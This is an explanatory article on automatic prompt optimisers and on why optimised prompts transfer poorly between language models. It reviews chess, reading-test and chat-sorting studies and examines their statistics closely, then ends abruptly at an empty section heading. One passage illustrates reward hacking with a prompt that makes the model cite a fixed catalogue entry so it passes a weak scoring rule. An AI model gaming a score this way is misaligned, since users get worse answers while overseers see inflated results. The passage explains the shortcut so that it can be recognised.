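# Automatic prompt optimisation: why optimised prompts fail on other models, and how scores come to reward false shortcuts

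## What does an automatic prompt optimiser do?

An automatic prompt optimiser is a program that searches for the prompt that makes a language model score highest on a task. The prompt is the text the model receives along with each input, and it contains instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. The optimiser doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Many of the best models are available only through an interface that gives customers no access to the weights. The prompt is then the main thing those customers can adjust, and doing so by hand is slow.

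Most optimisers use language models in two roles. The task model does the task, and the proposer model writes new versions of the prompt, though one model can do both. A scoring rule turns each version's results into a single number, the scalar objective, and the program returns the version with the highest number. In APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), an early optimiser that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, a language model drafted candidate instructions and the program chose among them by score. OPRO (Optimization by Prompting), which Yang and colleagues published in 2023, also gave the proposer a list of earlier instructions with their scores so that it could try to write a better one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general pattern as a search that scores the candidates, keeps the promising ones and has a language model write more like them.

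### One round of the search

Suppose a museum wants a model to answer visitors' questions from its catalogue. The task model receives a question and five numbered catalogue entries. It should return an answer and the number of the entry that supports it in JSON, a strict text format that other software can read. The search starts from a short initial prompt, which is also the baseline for measuring any gain: "Answer the question from the entries. Return JSON with an answer and a citation." A scoring program gives 1 if the output parses as JSON, the answer matches a reference answer and the citation is the number of one of the five entries, and 0 otherwise.

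The optimiser draws a batch of three questions and runs the task model on them. The first output is correct and scores 1. The second names the right painter but opens with "Here is the answer:", so the parser fails and the score is 0. The third gives the year the museum bought a picture, but the visitor asked when the artist painted it, so it also scores 0. The average score is 1/3.

Next, the optimiser sends the proposer model the current prompt, the questions, the outputs and the scores. It may add textual feedback, a written reason for each failure, such as "text before the opening brace broke the parser". The proposer returns the prompt with two new lines, one forbidding any text outside the JSON object and one advising care with dates. The task model answers the same three questions again. The second output now parses and the third is still wrong, so the average rises to 2/3. The optimiser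 therefore keeps the new prompt and scores it on a larger set of examples. If the score had stayed at 1/3, the optimiser would have discarded the prompt and asked for another. The process repeats until the budget of model calls runs out.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe roughly this procedure in *GEPA*, which is also the name of their optimiser. The museum's gain in this round came entirely from format, since the painter's name was right both times. The same can happen in real experiments. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) counted any unparseable reply as a wrong move, and they note that better formatting instructions alone could raise some models' scores.

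### How the optimisers differ

Five optimisers recur in the literature. They differ in the part of the prompt they edit and in the information that guides the edit.

| Optimiser | Edits | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| COPRO | instructions | a number |
| MIPROv2 | instructions and worked examples | a number |
| TextGrad | instructions | written criticism, with a number to decide what to keep |
| SIMBA | instructions and worked examples | a number, and the proposer's written comparison of good and bad runs |
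| GEPA | instructions | a number and written feedback |

All but TextGrad come with DSPy, a software library for programs that chain language-model calls together. COPRO is the simplest. It runs three rounds by default, according to *Optimizers*, a guide from DSPy's maintainers. In each round, the proposer writes ten candidate instructions, and the optimiser scores them on the training examples and keeps the best.

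*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2. MIPROv2 runs the task model on training questions and saves the runs that score well as candidate worked examples. The proposer then drafts instructions from the data, the program's code and those saved runs, without any information about why an output failed. A statistical model, updated after each small batch of scores, estimates which combination of instructions and examples is worth trying next.

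In TextGrad, one call to a language model criticises an answer, a second turns that criticism into advice about the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, used GPT-4o to optimise a prompt this way for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, whose accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The initial prompt told the model to think step by step, and the final one told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the count.

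The name comes from an analogy with the gradient, which training programs in ordinary machine learning use to work out which way to change each weight. The analogy is shaky. If criticism worked like a gradient, criticism based on wrong reference answers should make the prompt worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this on three reasoning datasets with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no significant loss of accuracy. They suspect that optimised prompts mostly pick up format and general advice (reason before answering, avoid concluding "unknown", stay under the length limit) and seldom include insights from particular questions. The evidence is decent when each new prompt replaced the old one automatically, with 30 runs per condition. It is weaker when a validation step chose the prompt, because they made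 only five runs and estimated that each comparison had a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect.

According to the DSPy source code, SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent) takes 32 questions, runs each one six times by default, and ranks them by how much their scores vary between runs, with the most variable first. For a question near the top of the ranking, either the proposer writes a rule after comparing a good run with a bad one, or SIMBA copies a worked example from the good run.

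GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) adds a selection rule to the museum's round. It keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one validation example, removes those that another prompt matches or beats on every example, and draws the next prompt to rewrite from the rest. A prompt that is mediocre overall but solves one hard question can therefore still be chosen. Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B. It gained 12.4 points over the initial prompts, while always rewriting the current best prompt gained 6.1. GEPA also depends heavily on the feedback it receives. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains that if the scoring rule returns only a number, the proposer receives only a stock sentence stating the score.

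Sources disagree on whether GEPA edits worked examples. Lesort and colleagues list them among its targets, but DSPy's documentation states that GEPA does not change the list of worked examples kept separately from the instructions. The instructions GEPA writes can still contain examples. One prompt that Agrawal and colleagues print includes a sample search query about the population of Madeira.

Optimising instructions seems to have become more useful than choosing examples as models have improved. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, using Llama-3-8B as the task model, found that choosing good worked examples beat rewriting the instructions on most of their tasks. The clear exception was a task that required different answer formats for people, dates and places, which are hard to convey with a few examples. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found the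 reverse with GPT-4.1 mini. Across six benchmarks, GEPA, which optimised only the instructions, raised scores by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2, which optimised both instructions and examples. They attribute this to newer models' better instruction-following as well as GEPA's design.

The chess study, by a separate team, had less consistent results. Lesort and colleagues ran six of DSPy's prompt optimisers (COPRO, MIPROv2, SIMBA, GEPA and two simpler ones that only add worked examples) on eight task models. Four models showed no significant gain from any optimiser. GEPA raised average accuracy for six of the eight models, but SIMBA produced the largest single gain, 7.6 points on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. GEPA improved that model's accuracy by less than one point.

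### Training, validation and held-out sets

A careful experimenter splits the examples into three sets. The proposer model may read the questions, outputs and reference answers in the training set. The optimiser receives only scores from the validation set, and uses them to choose among candidate prompts. The search doesn't use the held-out set, which many papers call the test set. The experimenter runs the winning prompt on it once, at the end.

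*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilt an optimiser called PE2 and ran it with 100, 200 or 300 examples. It split the examples in half, using one half to show the proposer its failures and the other to select among the rewrites, and kept a separate test set for the final prompt. The sizes of these sets vary widely between papers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 training, 100 validation and 100 test examples for object counting, while Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500, 500 and up to 2,000.

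The winning prompt's validation score is not good enough as a final result, even if the proposer never reads the validation questions, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 50 validation questions. Luck typically moves each score by about 6.5 points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the twenty would average about 82%, and the 12-point gain would be entirely luck. In practice, prompts tend to pass and fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

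Software does not always keep the training and validation sets separate. In DSPy, GEPA validates on the training set when the user supplies no validation set. SIMBA has no separate validation set. DSPy's source listing shows that its code prints "VALIDATION" and then scores the finalists on the full training set. A high "validation" score in a log may therefore come from the same questions that supplied the prompt's rules and examples.

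### The objective and its three substitutions

Written as a formula, the search is for

p⋆ = argmaxₚ (1/n) Σᵢ s( f(xᵢ; p), yᵢ )

Here x₁ to xₙ are the example inputs and y₁ to yₙ their reference answers. The term f(x; p) is the task model's output for input x under prompt p, and s is the scoring rule, which returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The formula averages s over the n examples, and argmax picks the prompt with the highest average. For the museum's first batch, n was 3 and the average rose from 1/3 to 2/3. Lesort and colleagues also include the model's frozen weights in f and minimise error where others maximise score, which is equivalent.

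Nobody can compute the best prompt exactly. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues explain that a prompt can be any string of text, the optimiser has no access to the model's gradients, and people running the search usually have few examples and a small budget. Optimisers therefore repeatedly propose prompts and test them.

The museum wants good answers to every question visitors will ask, from whichever model it is running. The formula substitutes something narrower for this goal in three places, and at each one the score can rise without visitors getting better answers.

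The n examples stand in for all future inputs. Agrawal and colleagues define the goal as the expected score over the whole distribution of tasks, but give the optimiser a finite training set and a limited number of runs. If the museum's training questions lean heavily on one room of Dutch paintings, the winning prompt may fill up with advice about those paintings. This is overfitting, and testing the prompt on new questions, with the same model and scoring rule, will show whether the gain holds.

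The scoring rule s is a proxy for quality. The museum's rule checks that the citation is the number of one of the five entries, but not that the entry supports the answer, so a prompt that told the model to cite entry 1 every time would lose no points. Raising the score without raising the quality it stands for is called reward hacking. Testing on new questions won't reveal it, because the same rule will accept the same bad citations. To find out whether the gain holds under a better measure, someone has to grade the outputs another way, for instance by opening the cited entries.

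Because f is one particular model, a prompt optimised for it may not help another. For example, a line that forbids opening remarks corrects a habit of the museum's current task model, but it would not help a replacement without that habit. Running the prompt unchanged on a different model, called cross-model transfer, tests whether the gain carries over. It may not, even when the gain on the original model is real. In the chess study, the prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

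A prompt can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Even a clean held-out score shows only how well a prompt works on new examples. Some experiments also change two things at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. Lesort and colleagues took prompts that had done well on chess puzzles and used them in short games against the chess engine Stockfish, measuring how much worse each move was than the engine's best. The average loss per move fell slightly for all three models whose prompts they optimised, but the change was not statistically significant. Both the positions and the measure were new, so it is unclear whether the prompts had fitted the puzzles too closely or whether puzzle accuracy was a poor guide to good play.

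## How often does an optimised prompt help a different model?

If the supplier withdraws the museum's model, the museum has to switch to another. It can keep the prompt it optimised for the old model, return to the short initial prompt, or pay for a new search. The choice depends on how the optimised prompt compares, on the new model, with the initial prompt and with the prompt a new search would find.

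Transfer gain compares the old prompt with the initial one. It is the target model's score with the transferred prompt minus its score with the initial prompt. The shortfall compares the old prompt with the result of a new search. If S(p) is the target model's score under prompt p, then:

transfer gain = S(transferred prompt) − S(initial prompt)

shortfall = S(prompt optimised on the target) − S(transferred prompt)

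If the museum's new model scores 60% with the initial prompt, 64% with the old prompt and 70% with a prompt optimised for it, the transfer gain is 4 points and the shortfall is 6. The two always add up to the gain from a new search, here 10 points. The museum would do better with the old prompt than with the initial one, though someone could fairly call this a failure to transfer because more than half of the available gain is missing. The old prompt does harm only if the transfer gain is negative.

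In the chess study, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.49% of the test puzzles with the initial prompt. When Lesort and colleagues optimised prompts on DeepSeek itself, the best of their six optimisers raised this to 16.28%. A prompt optimised on another model, Jev 1.13, raised it to 17.59%. The transfer gain is 17.59 − 14.49 = 3.10 points. The shortfall is 16.28 − 17.59 = −1.31 points, which is negative because the prompt optimised on Jev worked better on DeepSeek than the one optimised on DeepSeek itself.

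This comparison slightly favours Jev's prompt. The 16.28% is an average over three runs of GEPA, each of which could have produced a different prompt. The 17.59% is an average over three evaluations of a single prompt, chosen because it had the highest test score of all the prompts optimised on Jev. It would be fairer to compare that prompt with the best single prompt optimised on DeepSeek. The published averages and spreads put an upper limit on that prompt's score. Three scores with a mean of 16.28 and a standard deviation of 0.31 cannot include one above about 16.6, and every run of the other five optimisers must have scored lower than that. Jev's prompt therefore still scores higher by roughly one percentage point. However, DeepSeek gained more from Jev's prompt than any other model did, so this result should not be taken as typical.

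### Forty-nine pairs of models

The chess study's transfer experiment is the most informative one discussed here, partly because the study also measured how much each model gained from its own optimisation. Lesort and colleagues took 1,118 puzzles from the public database of Lichess, a chess website, and split them into training and test sets of 559 each. Each puzzle has a reference solution of one to five moves. The model receives the position as text, along with the side to move and a list of the legal moves, and solves the puzzle only if it finds the reference move at every step. The initial prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

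The proposer model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the test puzzles itself, far more than any of the eight task models. Each optimiser ran three times on each task model, except that SIMBA could not run on Jev. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Task model | Initial prompt | Best optimiser on that model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 (SIMBA) | +0.06 |
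| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 (GEPA) | +2.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 (GEPA) | +1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 (GEPA) | +0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 (GEPA) | +1.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 (SIMBA) | +7.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.48 (GEPA) | −0.24 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.90 | 32.74 (SIMBA) | +0.84 |

The transfer test covered eight models. The researchers took one optimised prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on each of the other seven, for a total of 49 pairs. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received prompts but supplied none because its best prompt was the initial one. The receiving model's average accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

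The results varied a great deal depending on which model the prompt came from. Jev's prompt helped all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. This is surprising because Jev, unlike the others, picks a move from a list of legal ones instead of generating text. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but harmed five of the seven others. Without Jev's prompt, scores rose in 24 of the remaining 42 pairs, fell in 16 and tied in two.

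Among these seven prompts, a large gain on the source model did not guarantee any gain on other models. The prompts that helped their own model more tended to transfer worse, but that pattern comes mostly from one prompt, and seven are too few to establish a general relationship.

Optimised prompts also sometimes lowered scores on the model they were optimised for. In the study, at least one run changed the prompt in 43 combinations of optimiser and task model. Average accuracy on the model's own test puzzles rose in 25 of these, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One of the simple optimisers that only add worked examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 8.5 points. Scores therefore fell in 37% of cases when the model stayed the same and 33% when it changed. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the transferred prompts were each source model's best, while the 37% covers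 every optimiser. Still, some apparent transfer failures may just reflect the ordinary risk that an optimised prompt lowers scores.

The table also shows that some targets had little to gain. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the four models that no optimiser significantly improved, did no better on average with any of the six optimisers. A transferred prompt may therefore fail to help Luna because optimised prompts in general don't help it.

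### Weak points in the chess results

The main problem is how Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts. For each source model, they picked the prompt with the highest accuracy in any single run on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. Although the proposer had no access to these puzzles, using them for selection meant they were no longer a held-out set. A prompt that happened to suit these 559 puzzles was more likely to be picked, and some of that chance advantage could carry over to other models. The selection also inflates each prompt's gain on its source model, probably by more, which would exaggerate how much the gain shrinks in transfer. Testing the chosen prompts on new puzzles, which the study's scripts can generate, would have avoided both effects.

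The significance tests also favour finding that prompts transfer. They are one-sided, so they can detect significant gains but not losses, and they don't show how many of the 16 falls were real. The researchers did not adjust for running many tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 49 tests would produce two or three false positives even if no prompt had any effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical outputs on every repeat, so the researchers marked every rise in its score as significant, however small.

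The tests also don't account for which puzzles were in the test set. They compare three evaluations of one prompt with three evaluations of another on the same 559 puzzles. One puzzle is worth 0.18 points, so the smallest of Jev's seven gains amounts to one extra puzzle, and even DeepSeek's gain of 3.10 points amounts to only about 17. If changing the prompt switched a tenth of DeepSeek's results between right and wrong, the standard error from the choice of puzzles would be about 1.3 points. DeepSeek's gain would probably still be significant, but most of the smaller changes would not.

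The games against Stockfish were also a weak test, because they were too few and too noisy to show whether the puzzle gains carried over. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played 30 games with each prompt, at no more than ten moves per game. The average loss per move did not drop significantly. DeepSeek's, for example, went from 4,608 to 4,517 hundredths of a pawn. A queen is worth about 900 on this scale, so a few disastrous moves dominate the average and would hide a modest improvement. Other measures look slightly better. DeepSeek and Qwen together lost by checkmate in 23 of 60 games with the initial prompt and 15 of 60 with the optimised ones, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

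### A larger matrix with a slightly negative average

A different task gave a less encouraging result. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested prompt transfer as a side experiment in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper mainly about when researchers can study an open model in place of a closed one. They used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all released in 2024 or 2025. The task was the third and hardest round of ANLI, a reading test in which the model decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. They ran GEPA separately on each model for 20 steps, then tried each winning prompt on the other ten models with 400 test items.

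That gives 110 pairs of different models. The average transfer gain was −1.4 points, meaning that the transferred prompt made the target model slightly less accurate than the initial prompt did. Moving a prompt from model A to model B also gave a different result from moving one from B to A.

Transferred prompts changed fairly few answers. On average, a model gave the same answer with a transferred prompt as with the initial prompt on 90.4% of items, so about 38 of 400 answers changed. The net loss of 1.4 points amounts to between five and six items. If every change was from wrong to right or from right to wrong, about 16 answers improved and 22 got worse.

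The same figures show how little a single pair can tell us. Give each item +1 if the transferred prompt turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the transfer gain. If 9.6% of the items are +1 or −1 and the average is −0.014, the variance is 0.096 − 0.014², which is still about 0.096. The standard error for 400 items is then

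√(0.096 / 400) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5 points.

The usual 95% range is about twice that in each direction, so a pair with a measured change of −1.4 points could have a true change anywhere from about −4.5 to +1.5. The real error may be slightly smaller, since some changes replace one wrong answer with another. But this calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. A second GEPA run on the same source model would probably produce a different prompt, which adds uncertainty that can't be estimated from one run per model.

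The average over 110 pairs is more reliable than the result for any one pair, but less reliable than the number of pairs suggests. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the average would be only 0.15 points. However, they all use the same 400 items, and the ten results for each target share one baseline score. If a target did unusually well with the initial prompt by chance, all ten transferred prompts would look bad on it. The standard error of the −1.4 average must lie between 0.15 and 1.5 points, but Chlenski and colleagues don't report it. There is good evidence that transfer brought no general benefit in this experiment, but weaker evidence that it did general harm.

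Twenty steps is also a short search, so the source prompts may have contained little worth transferring. One very small model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, behaved unlike the rest. A prompt optimised on Llama 4 Maverick changed 46% of Qwen's answers.

Chlenski and colleagues ran another test that helps to explain why the average is so close to zero. They gave every model the same ten varied prompts, all taken from a single GEPA search on GPT-4.1. For each pair of models, they checked whether a new prompt shifted both models' confidence in the same direction on the same items. It mostly didn't, and the shifts in one model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the other's shifts. The figure was about the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though their answers were very similar under any one prompt.

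### Which part of the prompt moves?

The two matrices measure transfer for whole prompts. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) optimised two parts of the prompt separately and found that they transferred differently. The model had to sort the messages in a busy chat room into conversations, deciding whether each message started a new conversation or continued an earlier one. They used a version of GEPA to rewrite either the task instructions or the layout in which the model saw the chat, which might, for example, group messages by conversation and list the participants. They also tried four ways of asking for the decision, such as having the model choose an earlier message or a whole conversation.

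On Qwen3.5-9B, the model used for the search, a better layout raised the average score in all four versions of the task. The best layout scored 68.7 out of 100, while the best handwritten prompt scored 57.5. Better instructions helped only sometimes. The pattern reversed when the researchers ran the same prompts on Gemma-4-12B-it. The optimised instructions beat the initial prompt in three of the four versions, and in the fourth the search had found no better instructions to transfer. The optimised layouts did worse than the initial layout in most versions.

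So the change that had helped Qwen most reliably was the one most likely to harm Gemma. This resembles the result for Flash Lite's chess prompt, though the team, task and optimiser were different. The best layout also raised Qwen's score from 47.3 to 66.9 on Slack conversations that the search had never used, so the layouts weren't simply overfitted to one chat room.

The evidence is still thin, because Takada and colleagues ran each search only once and tried only one target model. They evaluated each prompt three times, which measures how much scores vary between evaluations but not between searches. Another search on Qwen might have found a layout that also suited Gemma.

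### Cases where transfer worked

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report better results in *No Loss, No Gain*, which introduces an optimiser called GRACE. It rejects any rewrite that doesn't improve the validation score, and after five rejections in a row it shortens the prompt and makes it more general. They optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five difficult reasoning tasks and ran them unchanged on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. They conclude that GRACE's prompts transfer better than those of rival optimisers.

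Someone switching to GPT-4.1 would also want to know how much of the available gain the old prompt delivers, which that ranking of optimisers doesn't show. When Shi and colleagues ran GRACE directly on GPT-4.1, its average accuracy rose from 74.3% to 93.8%, so a transferred prompt could add ten points and still fall more than nine short. The room for improvement also varied widely between tasks. GPT-4.1 went from 43.0% to 94.5% on a task about geometric shapes, but only from 93.7% to 95.8% on one about detecting sarcasm. The sarcasm gain amounts to two questions out of 95, so no prompt could have shown much transfer on that task.

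In the same study, two handwritten prompts each clearly helped one model but made no clear difference to another. On the geometry task, the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 65.5% to 80.0%, while GPT-4.1's went from 43.0% to 40.0%. Worked examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 70.0%, while DeepSeek-V3's slipped to 62.0%. With 200 test questions, both gains are too large to be luck, but both losses could be. Shi and colleagues reran experiments whose results looked anomalous or far from what they expected. They did this to make the results more reliable, but it can also bias all these figures towards the results they expected.

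GEPA's developers report a stronger success. Prompts that GEPA optimised on a small model did better on a larger model than prompts that other optimisers produced directly on the larger one. By that comparison the shortfall was negative, as it was for Jev's prompt on DeepSeek. But part of the advantage may come from GEPA being a better optimiser. Measuring the effect of changing models alone requires both prompts to come from the same optimiser with the same budget.

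Optimised prompts may transfer better from weaker models to stronger ones than the other way round. Lesort and colleagues point to a 2022 study of RLPrompt, an optimiser that uses reinforcement learning, in which prompts worked well when moved from small models to larger ones but lost accuracy in the other direction. Jev's prompt fits this pattern, because Jev was one of the weakest models in the chess study and its prompt helped all the stronger ones. But Lesort and colleagues saw prompts from other models beat a target model's own prompt in only a few cases, and they describe transfer as depending on the particular pair of models.

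### Harm or a smaller gain?

The claim that optimised prompts often fail to transfer is well supported if it means that a gain on one model does not guarantee a gain on another. The chess puzzles, the reading test and the chat room all support this, and they involve different teams and mostly different models. The evidence that transferred prompts often do harm is weaker. Scores fell in a third of the chess pairs and, on average, in the reading test. But Lesort and colleagues did not test the falls for significance, and the average loss that Chlenski and colleagues found is smaller than the error on a single pair. The clearest examples of failed transfer are Flash Lite's chess prompt and the chat layouts that worked on Qwen but not on Gemma.

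Gains smaller than a new search would give are probably common too, but researchers have measured them less often because doing so requires a second search on every target model. Jev's prompt improved on the initial prompt for both DeepSeek and Flash Lite, but it did better than a new search only on DeepSeek. Flash Lite gained 7.57 points from its own best optimiser, and Jev's prompt added no more than 3.10 points to any model, so it fell at least 4.4 points short on Flash Lite.

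Most of this evidence comes from small or inexpensive models. Lesort and colleagues chose their models partly for cost, and the strongest one wrote the prompts but was never tested with a transferred prompt. It is still unknown whether prompts transfer more easily between the most capable models.

The museum can measure the transfer gain for a particular switch of models by running the optimised prompt and the initial one on the new model with the same test questions. If one answer in ten is right with one prompt and wrong with the other, 100 questions give a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to distinguish a real gain the size of DeepSeek's from noise. Halving that error would take about 400 questions.

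## Why does a prompt fit one model and not another?

Suppose the museum's prompt raised the old model's score by eight points but doesn't improve the new model's. There are five likely explanations. The prompt may correct mistakes that only the old model makes, or depend on how the old model formats its answers. It may require steps that the new model can't carry out, or already does better without being told to. Its wording or worked examples may happen to suit the old model's training. Or the eight points may have been mostly luck, so there was little to transfer.

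A direct test would change one of these properties, keep everything else fixed and check whether transfer changes. Researchers have done this for the order of worked examples and have come close for output format. A held-out test can show whether a gain was luck. The evidence on mistakes is only correlational, and the idea that a prompt's steps suit models of a certain strength is still mostly conjecture.

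### The new model makes different mistakes

A prompt line that corrects one of the source model's mistakes doesn't help a target model that doesn't make that mistake. Chlenski and colleagues give this as the reason for the slight average drop in accuracy they measured, but they didn't check whether the source and target models made the same mistakes.

In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) tested four small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, each of which can either answer directly or reason at length first. The four tasks were writing code and predicting a program's input, its output or the error it would raise. For each model, they collected the questions where reasoning at length turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. They used GPT-5.4-mini to explain what had made the difference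 and GPT-5.4 to condense the explanations into prompts with a few lines of advice. One prompt included the instruction to trace the program on the actual input and report the earliest failure.

They then ran each prompt on the other three models, without the long reasoning. This gave 228 evaluations, each with one source model, one target model and one batch of test questions. A model's own prompt raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and another model's prompt raised it by 1.3. Transferred prompts raised scores by 4.4 points on predicting errors and 2.7 on writing code, but lowered them by 0.7 on each of the other two tasks.

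Transferred prompts fixed 21.3% of the questions that both models originally got wrong and 47.3% of those that only the target model got wrong. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the prompts worked by correcting shared mistakes.

Faisal and colleagues also measured how closely each pair's successes and failures overlapped, using the coefficient

φ = (c_AB − c_A·c_B) / √( c_A(1 − c_A) · c_B(1 − c_B) )

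Here c_A and c_B are the shares of questions that models A and B answer correctly, and c_AB is the share that both answer correctly. If each model gets 60% right and both are right on 50%, φ is 0.14/0.24, or about 0.58. A value of 0 means that knowing one model's results doesn't help predict the other's. φ averaged 0.41, so the models tended to fail on the same questions. But the rank correlation between φ and transfer gain was only 0.10, which could easily be chance, and the 228 evaluations involve only twelve ordered pairs of models.

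This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but the evidence is correlational, and Faisal and colleagues generated only one answer per condition. Questions that the source model solved are probably easier than those that both models got wrong. Because the models' answers vary from run to run, the target might have solved many of these easier questions on a second attempt with its initial prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 47.3% is due to the transferred prompt. There were clearly many changes in both directions. The published averages imply that at least seven questions in a hundred went from wrong to right, and since the net gain was only 1.3 points, at least five or six must have gone from right to wrong.

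Two models can also fail the same question for different reasons. The larger Gemma model's prompts raised the smaller one's score by 4.2 points, but the smaller one's prompts lowered the larger one's by 2.4, even though the overlap in their failures is the same in both directions. A better test, which none of the studies discussed here ran, would sort the target model's mistakes by type and add a line to the prompt that corrects one type. If targets that often make that mistake gain no more than targets that rarely do, the explanation is wrong.

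### The output doesn't fit the parser

A transferred prompt can lose points because the target model gives the right answer in the wrong format. The model might wrap its JSON in a block of formatted text when the parser expects a bare object. This is easy to check, because format can't explain the loss if the model's outputs parse equally well with the transferred prompt and the one it's compared with.

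Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) studied the problem on a task where the model reads a product listing and returns attributes such as colour or screen size as JSON. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, they divided each prompt into three parts: the meaning of the task, such as attribute definitions and labelling rules; the output structure; and the conversation layout, which follows the provider's conventions. They kept the meaning fixed and searched for versions of the other two parts that suited the target model.

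With text inputs, the adapted prompts scored higher than the old prompt reused unchanged on all five models tested with both. The gains ranged from 0.5 F1 points on Nova Premier to about 1.4 on Nova Lite and Nova Pro. F1 combines the share of reported values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model finds. Gains of up to 2.9 points came from versions that also included product photographs, so they don't measure the effect of the prompt alone.

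Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that statements of meaning transfer reliably, while rules for enforcing the output structure and provider-specific formatting need adapting. Their experiment supports only the second claim, because they never tested whether rewriting the statements of meaning for a new model would help. It is also unclear what caused the improvement. With the adapted prompt, Nova Lite found more of the correct values, but a slightly smaller share of the values it reported were correct, so it may simply have become more likely to fill in a field. They list an experiment that would have helped to settle this, removing only the adaptation to each model's native chat format, but report no result for it.

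Format failures also account for the worst results in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, a study of shortened prompts. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) gave models a worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A program then deleted as much of the example as it could without changing the formulas the model produced, removing 65% of the characters on average. It was most likely to keep the labels, constraints and formulas that show what the output should look like.

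They tried each of six models' shortened examples on all six models, at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Of the 30 pairs of different models, 22 produced output in the required form at temperature 0, with an average accuracy of 78.1%, and 28 did at temperature 0.5, with an average of 75.1%. Transfer was common, but the published averages overstate its success because they leave out the pairs that produced nothing usable. Counting those pairs as zero lowers the averages to about 57% and 70%.

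Alfageeh and colleagues also claim that, among shortened examples, the longer ones transferred more reliably. They give both length and accuracy at temperature 0 for four of them. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Source model | Length in tokens | Average accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 43% or 49% (the paper gives both) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63 | 0% |
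| Gemma 2 9B | 90 | 96.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 153 | 88.8% |

The two longer examples did much better than the two shorter ones, but accuracy doesn't rise steadily with length. The best support for the claim comes from Qwen, whose example at temperature 0.5 was 97 tokens long and reached 93.4% on the other models. But the temperature had changed too, and all these results come from two test inputs, so the relationship between length and transfer is only a correlation. Putting the deleted text back into Qwen's 63-token example, piece by piece, would test it directly. Even then, optimised prompts may behave differently, because Alfageeh and colleagues cut these prompts to preserve an output, not to raise a score.

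### The steps are too hard or unnecessary

An optimised prompt often contains a procedure, such as listing the facts, checking each one and then answering. A weaker model may lose track of the steps, while a stronger model may already have a better method, or may write out so much working that it reaches its output limit before answering.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) argues for the second possibility after comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5. It calls the point at which added structure stops helping and starts to interfere "Prompting Inversion", and likens this to experts who perform worse when made to follow written rules. That is only an analogy, and the comparison shows that a prompt suits GPT-4o better than GPT-5 without explaining why.

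Faisal and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they ran the same prompt on the same model with and without long reasoning. Without long reasoning, the model's own prompt helped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, by 3.5 points on average. With long reasoning, it helped in 12 of 16, by 1.6 points. The gain may be smaller because the advice partly duplicates what the model works out for itself, or because scores were already higher with long reasoning, which left less room to improve.

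The idea that weaker models can't follow the steps has less support. The larger Gemma model's prompts helped the smaller one, as described above. In Lesort and colleagues' chess study, a prompt from the weaker Jev helped the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prompts can therefore sometimes transfer in either direction between weaker and stronger models.

A researcher could test this explanation by checking the target model's outputs under the initial prompt for the steps, then deleting those steps from the transferred prompt. If the score doesn't recover, the added steps didn't cause the drop.

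### The wording or examples suit one model

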